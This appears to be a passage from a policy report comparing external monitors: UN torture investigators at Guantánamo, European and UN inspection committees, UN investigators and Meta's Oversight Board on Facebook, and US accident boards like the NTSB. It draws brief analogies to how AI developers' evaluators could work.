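The Biden administration eventually accepted the standard terms. According to *UN Special Rapporteur Releases Guantánamo Report* (McBrien, 2023), Ní Aoláin's visit to the United States ran from 6 February to 6 May 2023, and she was the first UN investigator to get access to the detention centre. The Independent reported that she spent four days at the base. Only 34 of the 779 men and boys who had been held there were still in the prison.

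She described her meetings with detainees as confidential and unsupervised. In *UN Finally Gets to Visit Guantánamo*, the campaigner Andy Worthington argued that it would be unreasonable to suppose nobody was listening, given how closely the military had watched these men for years. An expert has no good way to rule out eavesdropping. Even if nobody was listening, some detainees may have held back because they thought someone was.

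The visit produced evidence that the 2006 report lacked, including evidence of what was adequate. Ní Aoláin found that the beds, sanitation, food and recreation in the two camps in use met international standards for most detainees, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that she acknowledged improvements in recent years. A critic who had never been inside could not have said this with any confidence, and saying it made her harder to dismiss as hostile.

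She could also describe the daily routine. Worthington (2023), in *After First Ever Guantánamo Visit, U.N. Rapporteur Finds Dehumanized, Traumatized Men*, quotes her findings at length. Staff called detainees by number instead of name and restrained them whenever they moved them. The detainees and their lawyers couldn't read the camp's operating procedures without a court order, and even some guards told her they found the way the rules worked arbitrary and confusing. All the doctors worked for the Defense Department, and many detainees did not trust them because earlier medical staff had taken part in torture. The prison offered no rehabilitation for torture victims. She concluded that the cumulative effect was, at a minimum, cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

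Ní Aoláin published her report on 26 June 2023 alongside a one-page US response. Because she had visited, the government could no longer complain that the UN had not. It thanked her, promised to review her recommendations carefully, and said it disagreed "in significant respects" with many of her factual and legal claims. Just Security's *Takeaways from the UN Special Rapporteur Report on Guantanamo* called the government's brief statements about medical care and family contact misleading, though Ní Aoláin sits on that website's board of editors. On the five-level scale, the US response was a reply with a vague promise.

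The clearest concrete change was a small one: the military lifted a ban on prisoners taking their artwork when they left. Worthington partly credits Ní Aoláin and the UN's expert on cultural rights for this. The number of prisoners also fell, from 30 when the report came out to 15 by January 2025. However, the government had already approved 16 of those 30 for release, so the releases are weak evidence that her recommendations made a difference. Congress was also paying attention to the ageing prisoners' medical needs, which the Red Cross had raised in April 2023 in a public warning on its 146th visit. Common Dreams described the warning as rare.

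The Red Cross's quieter work may have done as much for the prisoners' daily lives as Ní Aoláin's four-day visit. The Red Cross had been going to the prison for two decades, and Ní Aoláin credited it and the detainees' lawyers with restoring contact between almost all the men and their families.

### Committees with a right to enter

A government that joins an anti-torture treaty can give inspectors permission in advance, so they don't have to ask before each visit. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture has worked this way since 1989 in the member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has done the same since 2007 in the countries that have joined a later treaty, the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture. More than 90 countries have joined it, but the United States has not,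 so the subcommittee could not have used the treaty to enter Guantánamo.

| | UN special rapporteurs | European committee | UN subcommittee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's consent | For each visit | Once, by joining the treaty | Once, by joining the treaty |
| Private interviews | If the government accepts the standard terms | Treaty right | Treaty right |
| Report | Public | Confidential unless the state agrees to publish | Confidential unless the state agrees to publish |
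| If the state won't cooperate | Cancel, or report from outside | Public statement, by a two-thirds vote | Ask the UN Committee against Torture to make a statement or publish the report |

Both bodies usually tell a government when they will visit, but they don't have to announce every place they will inspect. A delegation can turn up at a police station in the middle of the night. This gives officers less time to move a prisoner, clean a room or rehearse a story.

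By visiting places of detention in Turkey, the European committee found physical evidence of abuse that the authorities would probably have denied if asked by letter. In 1992, people who had been in police custody told the committee that officers had strapped them to a bed and given them electric shocks. In an interrogation room at the Ankara police headquarters, the delegation found a low bed with eight straps that matched the description. In Diyarbakır it found equipment for hanging people by the arms, ready for use.

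The committee published these findings in December 1992, in its first public statement. Normally it sends its report to the government in confidence, and the government decides whether to release it. Most European governments now do, usually with their own response, although Russia kept most of its reports secret. The committee can issue a public statement without permission only if a government refuses to cooperate or to improve the situation. It has made roughly a dozen such statements in more than three decades.

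Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to open its prisons to inspectors, because it can fix problems before anyone else hears about them. The threat of a public statement gives it a reason to do so. But citizens may go years without learning what the inspectors found, and a government can put off a public statement for a long time by making minor improvements and continuing to talk with the inspectors.

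Statements do not always work either. In 1996 the committee issued a second one about Turkey, after its delegation found electric shock equipment at the Istanbul police headquarters. Turkey made its larger reforms to police custody over the following years, when it was also trying to join the European Union. The results were better in Belgium. The committee issued a statement in 2017 because strikes by prison staff kept leaving inmates without proper food, hygiene or time outdoors. In 2019 the Belgian parliament passed a law requiring a minimum level of service. Belgian courts had also been ordering the state to act, so the committee was probably one cause among several.

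A legal right of entry also doesn't guarantee access. The UN subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia in October 2022 because officials in New South Wales and Queensland kept its members out of several places of detention, and it abandoned the visit the following February. Australia is a stable democracy and had joined the treaty voluntarily, but the subcommittee could do no more than publicise what had happened.

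### Does monitoring reduce torture?

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tried to answer this question in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). They worked with researchers in 16 countries, including Argentina, Georgia, Indonesia, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and the United Kingdom, to estimate how much torture took place in each country each year from 1985 to 2014. They also scored the measures meant to prevent torture, rating legal requirements separately from what officials did in practice. They then used statistics to see which measures were associated with less torture.

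The study sorted measures against torture into four groups. Safeguards during detention had the strongest association with a fall in torture, provided that police applied them. These safeguards include telling the family about an arrest, letting the detainee see a lawyer and an independent doctor, and not holding anyone in secret places. Prosecuting torturers came next. Monitoring had a smaller but measurable effect, and bodies that only received complaints had no clear effect. The last result fits the modest record of the UN experts' letters, which also begin with a complaint.

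In the study, the monitoring powers that mattered most were arriving unannounced and interviewing detainees in private. This gives some empirical support to the experts who insisted on private interviews at Guantánamo in 2005, which the United States refused to allow.

The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) commissioned the research. It campaigns for prison monitoring, so it had an interest in a favourable answer, but the study does not read as advocacy, since it ranked monitoring third out of four. APT acknowledges that the researchers did not set out to evaluate the bodies that the Optional Protocol created. Each state that joins has to set up a national inspection body and admit the UN subcommittee. Only two of the 16 countries had a working national body, and only for part of the period, so the findings provide little evidence on whether that system works.

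Torture is also very hard to count, and active monitors uncover more of it, which could make monitoring look less effective than it is. Monitoring can also look more effective than it is. When a dictatorship falls, the new government may admit inspectors, prosecute torturers and retrain the police in the same few years, and the inspectors then get some of the credit for improvements that came from the change of regime. Thirty years of data from 16 countries can't fully separate these effects.

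*Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, a critique published with a response from Carver and Handley, argues that the results allow a different interpretation because the preventive measures affect one another. Suppose that officers start letting detainees call a lawyer because inspectors keep visiting the police station and asking to see the record of phone calls. A statistical model that compares the two measures could attribute any fall in torture to the phone calls and none of it to the inspections. Ranking monitoring below safeguards would then be a mistake, since monitoring led the officers to apply the safeguard. Monitoring may also depend on other measures, since inspectors may achieve little where no lawyer or prosecutor can act on what they find.

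Work on measuring the effect of the UN experts' own visits is at an earlier stage. Geneva Academy's *Research Provides Critical Insights to Understand the Impact of Interventions* (2023) introduced a framework by Jonathan Andrew for tracking an expert's progress against planned results. The academy intended to discuss it with the experts and their UN staff. Using it would at least make experts state in advance what they hope a visit will change.

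National inspection bodies could run a stronger test. They are responsible for far more police stations than they can visit, so they could choose some at random, inspect them without warning, and compare how detainees are later treated there and at the other stations. The comparison might understate the benefit of inspections, because officers at the other stations would know they could be inspected too and might also treat detainees better.

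## Facebook under UN investigators and Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook has had two very different monitors. In 2018, UN investigators looking into atrocities in Myanmar criticised the company. They could say what they liked, but had no right to see its data or question its staff. Since 2020, an Oversight Board that the company created, and pays for through a trust, has reviewed its decisions about individual posts. The Board gets answers from Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, but only on subjects that Meta has agreed to let it review.

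### Myanmar in 2018

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Human Rights Council had set up a fact-finding mission on the country earlier that year. Myanmar's government refused to cooperate with the mission or with Yanghee Lee, the special rapporteur on Myanmar, and barred both from the country, according to the UK government's *Human Rights Council 37* (2018). The mission instead interviewed refugees, studied satellite images of burned villages and collected Facebook posts. Irving (2018), in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, notes that the mission's evidence of genocidal intent included a post in which the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job".

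The mission's experts could hardly avoid Facebook, though it was not their main subject, because most people in Myanmar who used the internet did so through it. On 12 March 2018, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the country. Lee said that Facebook had turned into a "beast", according to TRT World's *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Rohingya crisis*. Arab News' *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Myanmar crisis* reported that the company had no immediate comment.

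The mission also reported content to Facebook itself, and its UN mandate apparently gave it no more influence over the company's moderators than any other user had. Its report to the UN Human Rights Council describes a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared or reposted it more than 1,000 times, and many commenters called for him to be killed. The mission reported the post four times through the ordinary reporting system, and each time Facebook answered that it did not break the rules. Nobody replied to an email to an official company address. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the mission got help from a contact at the company, but months afterwards the mission found at least 16 copies still online.

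On 27 August 2018, the mission published its main findings. It named six senior military figures and called for criminal investigations into genocide. In a short passage about social media, it told the UN Human Rights Council that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective", although it had improved in recent months.

Within hours, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations from the site in Myanmar, including Min Aung Hlaing and the army's television network. It had never before banned a country's military or political leaders, a spokeswoman said in a report carried by Firstpost. In all, it removed 52 pages, 18 accounts and one Instagram account, which together had almost 12 million followers. Facebook (2018) cited the UN report as the latest evidence against many of the 20, but only 13 of the 71 removals concerned the 20. The other 58 were pages and accounts that posed as independent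 news and opinion sites while secretly promoting the army's views, and Facebook said it had found them in its own investigation.

In October, Facebook took down another 13 pages and 10 accounts with links to the army, and in December a much larger network that included 425 pages.

On 5 November, between those two rounds, Facebook published a human rights assessment by BSR, a non-profit that advises companies. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. He also reported that Facebook had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages as reviewers, one short of its target for the year.

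Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept control of the text. BSR interviewed 60 people in Myanmar. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised the assessment as evasive. Under UN principles, companies should "identify and assess" any harm they are involved in, but BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" it. According to this critique, BSR discussed Facebook's role in the atrocities only briefly, focused on the future, and did not address the UN mission's criticisms.

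### Did the mission cause the changes?

Others were pressing Facebook at the same time. On 5 April 2018, six organisations in Myanmar wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. They complained that Facebook relied too heavily on outsiders to find dangerous posts and had no proper way to deal with emergencies. Their example was a set of chain messages from September 2017 that warned Buddhists of an imminent attack by Muslims, and Muslims of one by Buddhists. Local groups linked these messages to at least three violent incidents.

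Less than a week later, Zuckerberg admitted to the US Congress that Facebook had been "too slow" to respond to hatred and violence in countries such as Myanmar, according to the mission's report to the UN Human Rights Council. The hearings were mainly about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data, so he already had a strong reason to show that he was dealing with the company's failings.

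Facebook's figures suggest that much of the improvement came before the August report. In the last quarter of 2017, the company found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it. This share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, so 39 of the 50 percentage points came by the end of June. The figures don't measure how much hate speech both Facebook and its users missed. The mission also noticed that Facebook removed posts faster from April onwards, including posts the mission had reported. This followed Darusman and Lee's public statements in March, but the open letter and the hearings took place at the same time, so the dates alone can't show which of them mattered most.

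The press deserves some of the credit too. Facebook thanked the New York Times for sharing information that led to the October removals. According to Fortune (2018), the newspaper had reported that the army was running pages that claimed to be about beauty and entertainment. The journalists embarrassed the company and also told it which kinds of pages to look for.

The UN mission's influence is easier to see in the ban on the generals. Facebook announced the ban, the first of its kind for the company, on the day the mission's report came out, and cited the report. It must have prepared part of the announcement in advance, because it could not have investigated dozens of disguised pages in a few hours. But the report probably affected the timing, and it gave Facebook an outside authority to cite for a decision that would anger a powerful army. UN resolutions seem to have helped the World Bank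 in a similar way when it cut lending to condemned governments.

The mission probably also influenced what Facebook did with the material it removed. In June 2018, the company told the mission that its policies did not allow it to preserve such content. In August, it announced that it was preserving everything from the banned pages and accounts. In its full recommendations, reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, the mission asked platforms to keep removed material indefinitely for courts and other investigators. BSR also recommended preserving data, but its report came out after Facebook had changed course. By August 2020, Facebook had begun to give the data to UN investigators collecting evidence for future trials.

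The mission had less success when it asked Facebook for figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, which the company said it could not provide. Irving pointed out that Facebook's August announcement did not mention the request. Irving also doubted that banning accounts would be enough while Facebook's algorithms kept promoting posts that made people angry or afraid. The ban was visible and could be carried out in a day, while changing how Facebook ranked posts could have affected its business everywhere.

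### What came too late, and what lasted

By the time Facebook banned the generals, more than 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh and at least 10,000 people had died, according to UN Geneva (2018). The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) later studied 43 of the pages that Facebook removed in August 2018, covering their posts from July to December 2017, in the weeks before the army's attacks and during them. Facebook therefore removed the pages about a year after their removal might have done the most good.

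Nobody knows how many lives earlier action would have saved. The mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had made people more receptive to incitement. But it said independent research was still needed into how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

The UN's criticism also came too late, as Darusman and Lee spoke more than six months after the attacks began. People in Myanmar had seen the danger in 2014, when posts about an alleged rape apparently set off riots in Mandalay. The local groups had the information when it was most useful, but Facebook was slow to act on their concerns, as it later admitted. UN investigators had more authority, but governments created their mission in response to abuses that had already happened.

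Some of the improvements seem to have weakened since. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to allow or require their restriction. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The group waited a month before reporting any of them, and 132 disappeared in that time. It then reported the other 100 through ordinary user accounts. Facebook accepted three of the reports, and appeals led to the removal or restriction of a few more posts, but over a third of the 232 stayed up. The UN mission had the same problem eight years earlier, when it reported the post about the human rights defender.

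The sample was not random, and the group could not tell whether Facebook or the users themselves had deleted the posts that disappeared. No comparable test exists from 2018 or 2019, so we can't say how far standards have fallen. The group found that Facebook's enforcement reports now give only global totals, with no separate figures for Myanmar. It also points to a sharp worldwide fall in Facebook's own detection of hate speech after January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced a new approach to moderation. It does not claim to have shown that this policy caused the results in Myanmar.

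### What the Oversight Board can order

In 2019, Facebook set up a trust with $130 million to fund the Oversight Board, which chose its first cases in October 2020. Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back, and the trust, not Meta, pays the Board's members and staff. This protects the Board from losing its budget over a single unwelcome decision. But the trust has no other major donor, so the Board will eventually need more money from Meta or another donor. By late 2025, the Board had begun early discussions with other technology companies, according to Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*.

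The Board decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. It issues standard decisions after a full review, summary decisions when Meta has already reversed its decision, and expedited decisions in emergencies. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, all three are binding. The Board can therefore give Meta orders, which the UN mission could not, but this power comes from rules Meta agreed to, not from law.

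The Board makes non-binding recommendations in its standard decisions and in its policy advisory opinions, which deal with broader questions. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) confirms that the company has 60 days to respond publicly to these recommendations, which it can reject. UN experts also typically give governments and companies 60 days to answer a letter, but Meta has made a standing commitment to reply to the Board.

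Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that in September 2026 the Board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor's video had to come down because it contained hate speech against refugees. Meta had to remove the deepfakes but was free to reject all nine recommendations, even though the recommendations could affect far more people.

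### Who counts the recommendations

Meta and the Board both track what happens to the recommendations, and they publish different figures.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Recommendations it had answered by 31 December 2025 | 326 |
| Meta | Status of the recommendations listed in its report for the second half of 2025 | 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term, 2 with no further updates |
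| Oversight Board | Share of more than 300 recommendations that Meta had implemented by December 2025 | 75% |

The first figure, from Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, is a count of replies, including any refusals. The second row adds up the categories in an appendix by Meta. It covers only 89 recommendations, presumably because Meta had finished reporting on most of the others. Fewer than a quarter of the 89 were complete.

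The 75% figure comes from the Board's report on its first five years, as summarised in *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). It would amount to at least 225 recommendations, a far better record than that of the UN experts' letters. But the Board can ask for something as small as a clearer sentence in a rule, while the experts often ask a government to free someone it wanted to imprison.

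The headline percentage also does not show how many of the changes anyone outside Meta could confirm. The Oversight Board gives a recommendation its best rating, "Implementation demonstrated through published information", only when there is public evidence that Meta carried it out. It has a separate rating for cases in which Meta says it has made a change, or was already doing what the Board asked, but has published nothing to prove it. The number of recommendations with the best rating is a more reliable measure of the Board's record than the total Meta says it has carried out, though neither figure shows what Meta would have done without the Board.

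Evidence about the effect on users is thinner. Meta says it mostly assesses the impact of the Board's recommendations by analysing its own internal data, though the Board checks some cases with research tools that Meta provides. Turner reports, for example, that Meta now notifies more users when it removes their posts after a government formally reports the posts for breaking local law. Over one year, the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. This is a change in practice, the fourth of the five levels of response, but only Meta can check the numbers.

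The Board has also published data on a protest slogan that translates literally as "death to Khamenei", referring to Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time. Meta had been treating the slogan as a threat of violence. After the Board ruled that people should be able to use it in protests, the number of Instagram posts containing it rose by 29%. The protests themselves may have caused some of this increase.

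Meta has been slower to act on a recommendation that would make its performance easier to judge. After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the Oversight Board asked the company to measure whether its efforts to protect elections were working, and to share the results. On 20 October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still had no public metrics for this, although it often published totals such as the number of accounts removed (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had recently removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board called both actions enforcement errors.

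### A major decision made without the Board

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its paid professional fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, which users write and rate. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech and cut back its automated searches for less serious violations. Meta did not consult its Oversight Board about any of these changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*.

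These changes probably affected more posts than all the Board's rulings on individual cases combined, but they don't lower its implementation rate because it had made no recommendation for Meta to reject. A monitor can therefore have an excellent record on the questions it gets to consider without influencing the most important one. The same could happen to an evaluator if an AI developer asks it to test a model's safeguards but not to comment on whether to release the model.

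In April 2025, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had examined their effects on human rights. Meta did not reverse the changes. That November, it asked the Board a narrow question about introducing community notes in other countries. The Board's opinion of March 2026, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, recommended factors for Meta to consider when deciding which countries to leave out. It also warned that the notes could lead to harm in places with repressive governments, armed conflict or high-risk elections. Meta said it was implementing the first recommendation "in part".

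In September 2026, Meta announced that it would test community notes in 16 Latin American countries, where they might replace professional fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with following its advice to test carefully before a wider launch. But the Board said that some of the 16 countries had the risks it had warned about, and that it was still waiting for the first report it had requested on how Meta would judge those risks. It also wanted Meta to publish evidence on how the notes were working in the United States before expanding them.

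The Board added that Meta had previously told it that fact-checking and community notes served different purposes. If so, a successful test of community notes would be a poor reason to drop the fact-checkers. Because Meta had consulted the Board, the public could compare Meta's earlier statement with its new plans. The UN mission had little such information about Facebook in 2018.

So far, the Board appears to have influenced how Meta introduces the notes, but not whether it does. Even that is uncertain, because a company would normally test a product in a few countries first anyway.

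### Does the Board make Meta look more accountable than it is?

Tech Policy Press calls the Board "quasi-independent", and some critics are much harsher. In 2020, a group of academics and campaigners set up a rival, the Real Facebook Oversight Board, arguing that the official one was too limited to hold the company to account. On this view, having respected lawyers and former politicians debate individual posts makes Meta look accountable while it keeps control of its algorithms, advertising and business strategy. It might also persuade legislators that they don't need to regulate.

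Meta does use the Board in this way. Turner, writing for the company, describes it as "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" and says regulators and policymakers increasingly look to it. This doesn't prove that any government has held back from regulating Meta because of the Board. The European Union introduced tougher rules for large platforms after the Board began work.

In its defence, the Board says in its five-year report that Meta has upheld its rulings and publicly answered its recommendations, and that this has made the company more transparent and accountable. It can also point to its statements in September and October 2026, which criticised Meta openly and in detail. The Board also consults people outside the company. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* is by people who had submitted evidence for that opinion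 and taken part in one of the Board's meetings.

This is a good answer to the charge that the Board simply does what Meta wants, but a weaker one to the complaint about the Board's limits, because a monitor can be honest and outspoken about the cases it receives while the company makes its biggest decisions outside them. Those limits can change, but only with Meta's agreement. After years of complaints from users who had lost their accounts, the Board planned to start reviewing account removals in 2026, beginning with a case it expected Meta to refer.

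## Accident investigators who can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a safety rule. But it can demand evidence, which the UN's experts can't, and its authority comes from Congress, not from the companies it investigates. The US Chemical Safety Board has similar legal powers but less money and political support, so its record helps show what a monitor can achieve with those powers alone.

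The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully separate in 1974 because the department's own rules might contribute to an accident. According to the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, it had 416 staff in September 2025. The president nominates its five board members and the Senate confirms them.

### How an investigation works

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 soon after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. To establish this, investigators needed access to the aircraft, the factory's records and the people who had worked on the panel.

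Under a statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *Inspections and autopsies*, NTSB staff may enter the site of an accident and inspect any record related to the investigation. The U.S. Code also lets the NTSB subpoena witnesses and evidence, and take anyone who disobeys to federal court. Even so, companies can be slow to cooperate. Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained to a Senate committee that Boeing had not named everyone on the team that handled the doors. Boeing supplied the list soon afterwards.

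The NTSB's few hundred staff can't be experts on every engine, ship and signalling system, so it brings in outsiders through what it calls the party system. For example, it invites the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to send technical staff to work alongside its own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part in every aviation investigation. Lawyers and insurers can't join. The companies learn about a defect as soon as the investigators do, and can start fixing it before anyone writes a report.

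A manufacturer that is party to an investigation has a strong interest in blaming the pilot. RAND, a research organisation, warned about such conflicts of interest in a study of the party system around 2000. The NTSB's main protection is that the parties usually have opposing interests, so the union's experts will challenge a manufacturer that blames the crew. The parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on it.

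The NTSB controls what becomes public during an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash because the company had released information without permission. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about the Alaska Airlines investigation after an executive discussed the case with reporters. No company or government department can edit the final report or stop its publication. AI developers, by contrast, can often influence what their evaluators publish and when.

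Federal law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use much of the factual evidence. This makes it less risky for an engineer to admit a mistake to investigators, but victims' families need their own experts to prove what caused an accident. The NTSB gets franker witnesses but loses some of the influence that a monitor can have through the courts.

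### The duty to reply

When the NTSB sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the U.S. Code requires a formal written reply within 90 days. The secretary can agree to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it, or refuse, and must give a timetable for anything adopted and reasons for anything refused. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the secretary must also report to Congress each year on unfinished work and explain any missed deadlines.

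Companies have no legal duty to reply to the NTSB's recommendations, though its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all recipients to do so within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

The NTSB then judges the reply and publishes its assessment. A new recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". If the recipient's plans are inadequate, the NTSB can label the response unacceptable and keep the recommendation open while it argues for better plans. It closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient does what the NTSB asked, does more, or finds another adequate solution. If the recipient refuses and the NTSB sees no point in continuing to argue, it closes the recommendation as unacceptable.

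For example, in 2018 a helicopter on a sightseeing flight came down in New York's East River and five passengers drowned. The operator had used an exception for "aerial photography" to fly under looser rules. The NTSB asked the FAA to define that term more narrowly in its regulations. The FAA answered that its guidance to inspectors was enough and it would do nothing more. In 2025 the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. A reply like this would have counted as a substantive response in the UN's statistics.

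### What the acceptance rate measures

The NTSB says that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. Its performance report instead applies the 82% to all 15,682 recommendations it had issued. The first version is more plausible, and it implies that recipients have carried out roughly 70% of all NTSB recommendations. The rest include 1,143 that were still open in September 2025.

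The NTSB doesn't publish a separate rate for companies, but its figures for 2025 allow a rough comparison.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Other federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 27 | 1 | 96% |
| All other recipients, including companies, states and trade associations | 77 | 5 | 94% |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% |

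These figures suggest that companies accept recommendations more often than the FAA does, but they cover only one year and the numbers are small. The NTSB also counts closures by recipient, so a single recommendation to several railways can count as several successes. It may also ask different things of companies and regulators. In April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, it closed three recommendations after the manufacturer De Havilland Canada made changes that included revising a maintenance manual. A regulator often has to write a rule that binds a whole industry and defend it against companies that would have to pay to comply.

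The rate also leaves out unresolved disagreements. Another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open at the end of 2025, and the NTSB considered the responses to them unacceptable. Of these, 60 were addressed to the FAA and 62 to the road safety regulator. The NTSB can keep such recommendations open for decades, and they don't lower its acceptance rate while they are open.

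Still, this is better evidence than Meta's reports on its own progress, because the monitor decides whether the recipient has done enough, though it doesn't prove that the NTSB caused the changes. The NTSB also recorded 356 "safety actions" in 2025, meaning improvements that organisations made without a formal recommendation, but it acknowledges that some may have happened independently of its investigations. In one of the clearer cases, investigators told Boston's transit authority that cameras would have helped them learn why a streetcar driver passed a double red signal, and the authority began installing cameras on all its streetcars.

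### Positive train control

Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The NTSB spent half a century trying to get American railways to install it.

In 1969, two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut. The NTSB later counted this as the first of 154 accidents it had investigated by 2019 that positive train control could have prevented. More than 300 people died in those accidents. According to Progressive Railroading, the NTSB first recommended automatic train control in 1970, put it on its list of "most wanted" improvements in 1990, and held a symposium in 2005 to revive discussion with the industry and regulators.

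On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran through a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the driver had been texting and that positive train control would have stopped his train. About a month after the collision, President Bush signed a law requiring the system on major freight and passenger lines by the end of 2015.

The NTSB's earlier work probably contributed to the law, because it gave legislators who wanted to act quickly a specific remedy and decades of accidents to show why it was needed. Its Chatsworth report can't have contributed, since the investigation did not finish until 2010. The House had also passed a version of the rail safety bill in 2007, so some legislation might have followed even without the collision. But the NTSB had been making much the same argument for 38 years, and Congress set a deadline only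 after the collision killed 25 people.

The main obstacle was cost. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rules, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The NTSB does not have to weigh the cost of a recommendation against other ways of saving lives, but regulators usually do. A regulator may therefore have a good reason to reject a recommendation, and a monitor whose recommendations were all adopted could still make an industry spend money badly.

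The railways also missed the deadline. In June 2015, the NTSB (2015) told Congress that positive train control was still not fully in place. The month before, a passenger train had derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, on a curve where the system would have slowed it down. Congress extended the deadline, eventually to the end of 2020, when the railways finished the work. According to Carrier Management (2023), it took 12 years and cost roughly $15 billion.

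In November 2009, when the system was still years away, the NTSB reported an 83.7% acceptance rate for its rail safety recommendations. Its most important recommendation to the industry had hardly affected that rate.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB. It investigates the causes of serious accidents at chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. According to the CSB's *Legislative Authority*, the board can enter the site, subpoena witnesses and order companies to answer questions in writing. No other agency can review its reports before publication, and nobody can use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor must answer its recommendations within 180 days and explain any refusal.

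But it is a much smaller organisation. Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* puts its budget at about $14 million and its staff at fewer than 50. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports that it has not had a full five-member board since 2011. By May 2026 the board had two members.

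The CSB has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, and Maui News reports that companies, trade associations and state regulators adopted many of them. California, for instance, tightened its refinery rules in 2017, after the CSB investigated a fire at a Chevron refinery in Richmond.

The CSB has had less success with federal regulators. In 2006 it recommended a national workplace standard to prevent combustible dust explosions. In February 2008, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The House passed a bill to require a standard, but the Senate did not, and the Labor Department later dropped its own plans for one. The Chatsworth collision the same year led to a law within weeks. In both cases, federal investigators had recommended a solution before the disaster, so a good recommendation followed by a shocking accident isn't always enough to bring about new rules.

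The CSB has also struggled to use its legal right to evidence when a company resisted. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The CSB sent five subpoenas to Transocean, the rig's owner, which did not fully comply. Transocean argued that the CSB could investigate only a "stationary source" of gas, and that the rig was a vessel. More than four years after the explosion, an appeals court ruled for the CSB in Reavley (2014), *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, partly because the rig's thrusters had held it in place over the well. A law on AI investigations could run into the same problem if it defined what it covers by reference to today's technology.

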